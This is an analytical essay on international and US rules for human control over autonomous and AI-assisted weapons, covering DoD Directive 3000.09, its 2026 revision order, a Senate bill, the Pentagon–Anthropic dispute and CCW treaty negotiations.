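The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. An object is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

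"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a ship's crew with 17 seconds can lawfully do much less checking than a planner working through a list of buildings. But commanders who choose to hurry can't always use lack of time as an excuse. If 25 analysts could compare every outdated record with a recent image in one shift, it would be hard to argue that this wasn't feasible for an attack planned weeks ahead.

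When attackers doubt whether an object that normally serves civilians, such as a school, is being used for military purposes, the Protocol requires them to presume that it isn't. It doesn't define doubt as a percentage. A software label of "military, 80%" doesn't resolve the doubt, because the score only measures how well that label fits compared with the others the software can choose from.

These duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. States disagree about what that implies. Germany derives a requirement for meaningful human control directly from the existing rules, while the United States accepts that people must make the legal judgements but denies that the law requires any particular form of control over the weapon. The duty to call off an attack suggests that somebody should be watching, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because artillery crews have never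 been able to recall a shell after firing it.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty already bans the weapon and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. They must also establish whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects.

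Reviewers can answer the last question for a shell largely from its accuracy and blast radius, but for a vehicle classifier they need error rates from the places where the army will use it. Software that misclassifies 1 per cent of vehicles in the open and 20 per cent of those under trees might be lawful in a desert and unlawful in a wooded suburb, so sensible reviewers would approve it only for certain conditions. Retraining the software could make those conditions out of date.

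Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. Targeting software may go unreviewed if lawyers treat it as an office tool. Article 36 covers "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, so lawyers have good grounds to review software that proposes targets.

### US Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the most detailed public rules of any major military. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it includes the American standard of "appropriate" human judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this standard requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which can then operate by itself.

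The 2023 version keeps the practical requirements of the 2012 policy, including realistic tests and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask an operator for further input. Operators need displays they can readily understand and feedback on what the system is doing. The services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and test later changes to the software to make sure safety features still work.

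The directive requires the services to minimise failures, but defines minimising them as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. An operator-supervised weapon must let people stop it before it causes "unacceptable levels of damage", so the operator doesn't necessarily have to be able to prevent the first wrong shot.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They examine the weapon's design, its risks to people and objects that aren't targets, test results, training and a legal review. A substantially different algorithm, target or environment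 requires new approval, though the directive doesn't define "substantially".

Several kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against urgent or saturation attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships in the same way
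- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under a law for the 2026 budget year, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver.

The second exception probably covers the Patriot and the Phalanx, the kind of weapon involved in the best-documented accidents. If so, the directive's strictest procedure would not apply to them, but the general duties on design, testing and training still would.

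The exceptions also mean that, in the two invented cases, the software used by the operator with ten seconds per target receives less scrutiny than the loitering munition, even though her control is weaker by most definitions. The directive does not count a type of target, such as howitzers, as a "specific target group", so the munition is classed as autonomous and needs senior approval. Software that prioritises or presents targets for an operator to select can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt. If the software is separate from any weapon, the directive doesn't apply to it.

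*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the directive should cover the software that directs an attack as well as the drone or missile that carries it out. This would help if the software could select and attack targets without an operator. But the proposed definition still applies only when no human intervenes further, so it would not cover a program that needed one click of approval.

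### Has the directive changed in 2026?

The Pentagon's requirement for appropriate human judgement seems to have still been in force in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service listed it as current policy on 26 March, and in June the president ordered an update to the directive containing it, which suggests that the directive still applied. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a Pentagon memo from January had apparently removed the requirement, but that seems to be wrong, or at least premature.

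That order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. Trump wants the military to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An update could therefore loosen the approval process, strengthen the monitoring requirements, or both.

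The deadline was 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by 5 December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough to analyse the risks and asked how the update would prevent friendly fire. It is also hard to judge how well the existing version works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

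### Targeting doctrine, Congress and a new command

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report based on internal documents. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises that report. Doctrine describes how staffs should normally work, so it may affect a reviewer's daily work more than a directive about buying weapons does.

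The new doctrine has not been released. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target*, a blog post by the technology company SoftwareSeni, interprets it as moving people from starting attacks to monitoring attacks that AI starts, which would be a change from "in the loop" to "on the loop." Without the full text, Bloomberg's report is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

Congress may put some limits into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the directive's review process legally binding, along with the rules on supervision, intervention and record-keeping described earlier. According to Arms Control Today, the draft also forbids using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

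A less prominent provision would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence on human control, but only if crews reported near misses honestly, which they may not do if they expect punishment.

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported on 15 June that the committee had sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The provisions will become law only if they survive a full Senate vote and negotiations with the House of Representatives, and the president signs the bill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not spell out what human judgement would look like. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to enforce much of the framework, but the administration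 has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

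The command's stated mission covers building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, not supervising them. But the memo also calls for the services to receive instructions on career fields for robotics. Soldiers who spend their whole careers with such machines might learn their weaknesses, which the Patriot crews that Hawley studied rarely had time to do.

### The dispute with Anthropic

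Companies that supply AI can restrict its military uses through their contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked the companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence but argued that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to power them.

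On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district court temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) concludes that the second ruling undid the first. It adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute over such weapons concerned possible future use.

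OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says the agreement also refers to existing policy requirements for human control. Those requirements are a weak safeguard if the agreement follows whatever policy is in force, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. They would be stronger if the agreement kept the directive's 2023 wording even after a rewrite.

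The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it may conduct. An officer can't base plans on software that a company might withdraw in the middle of a war. Trump's June memorandum therefore requires contracts or other measures that prevent companies from disabling or materially changing military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. But Amodei's objection was about reliability. A promise to obey the law does not make a model more reliable, so its reliability has to be tested no matter who has the final say.

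### The CCW draft

CCW member states have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. The draft text their experts debated in 2026 would require "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It includes clauses on whether users understand the weapon and on automation bias, so the negotiators have recognised that a person can approve attacks without really controlling them. But these clauses state general duties and don't specify how a state should test a user's understanding or how much automation bias is acceptable.

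More than 70 states supported a binding standard at the session in March. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith describes the user's intentions. The tactical director who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready status in 2003 presumably acted in good faith, but he didn't understand what his order would do.

Other governments differ over both the wording and the need for a treaty:

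| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| ICRC | New binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, with strict limits on all others |
| Germany | A binding ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and human control over all others |
| France | The same two-part approach, with more flexibility about when and how people exercise control |
| United Kingdom | Human involvement that suits the context, under existing law |
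| United States | Appropriate human judgement, under existing law |
| Russia | No new treaty; each state decides how to keep control |
| China | A ban in principle, but only on a very narrow class of weapons |
| Campaigners | A treaty that guarantees meaningful human control and bans weapons that target people |

The ICRC's proposal deals most directly with opacity. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale, allow them only where there are no civilians, and require people to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

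China's position is further from the campaigners' than it sounds, because it defines unacceptable weapons narrowly. A 2022 Chinese working paper describes them as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to develop beyond what people expect. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five characteristics, and a weapon with an off switch would not meet the description. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. In December 2024 it was one of only three states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 states supported.

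European governments agree on the principle of human control but not on the next step. In September 2025, France and Germany joined a statement that called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but Britain did not. The Lieber Institute counts 39 states behind the statement, while The Cove counts 42. The European Union's AI Act excludes military uses, but the EU has some financial influence because its defence fund pays only for projects that keep meaningful human control over lethal decisions.

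In November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference gave negotiators two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be a legally binding treaty or a political declaration. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Even a binding agreement would apply only to states that accepted it.

Some campaigners would prefer to negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions did. A smaller group of states could agree on stricter rules sooner, but the United States, Russia and China would probably stay out. The landmine treaty had some influence on countries that never joined it, partly because using mines came to seem shameful. Governments may find software they regard as essential to their defence harder to give up than mines.

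### How the rules compare with what supervisors need

A supervisor needs to understand the system, have enough time, cope with the workload and be able to intervene. Existing and proposed rules cover these needs very unevenly.

| What a supervisor needs | Additional Protocol I | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Implied by the duty to verify targets | Training, clear displays and explainable technology | Monitoring data |
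| Time to decide | Depends on what is feasible | Limits how long the weapon operates, but sets no minimum time for the operator | No minimum reported |
| Manageable workload | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No limit reported |
| Power to intervene | Duty to call off an attack once a mistake is apparent | Procedures for switching functions off, and a way to stop supervised weapons | Ways to intervene or terminate, and manual control as a fallback |
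| Measurable threshold | None | None stated | None reported |

Workload is the most serious omission. A well-trained reviewer with a clear display and a working "reject" button can still receive 100 recommendations an hour. The CCW draft's clause on automation bias might indirectly require a state to reduce that number, but the state could also claim to comply by giving reviewers a short lecture on bias.

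The directive comes closest to setting a measurable threshold. It requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, but gives no figures. Any such thresholds would also apply to the weapon's performance, not to its supervisor's ability to notice its mistakes.

In a 2018 paper, the US government answered the charge that "appropriate" is vague by arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, type of warfare and situation. American diplomats add that the law already requires judgement where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap the United States against less scrupulous enemies, and that people remain accountable anyway.

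The first argument is convincing. A rule that gave every operator at least a minute would disable a ship's defences, and a minute would still be too short to check an old record of a building. The argument about enemies is weaker because it could count against almost any restraint in war. Accountability doesn't replace control, since a commander can take full responsibility for a strike that nobody had a real chance to stop.

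Even the first argument only rules out a single threshold for all weapons. Each military could still set a different threshold for each system and use, and let inspectors check it. The Lieber Institute's commentary, which is sympathetic to the American position, recommends minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

For targeting software, testers could add known mistakes to a reviewer's normal work without identifying them, and remove them before anyone acted on them. If reviewers caught all of 30 independent mistakes, testers could use the 3/*n* rule to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that reviewers miss fewer than one in ten mistakes of that kind. This test would cost far less than 30,000 flights. The result would hold only for the workload tested, so a headquarters that doubled the number of recommendations per reviewer would have to repeat the test.
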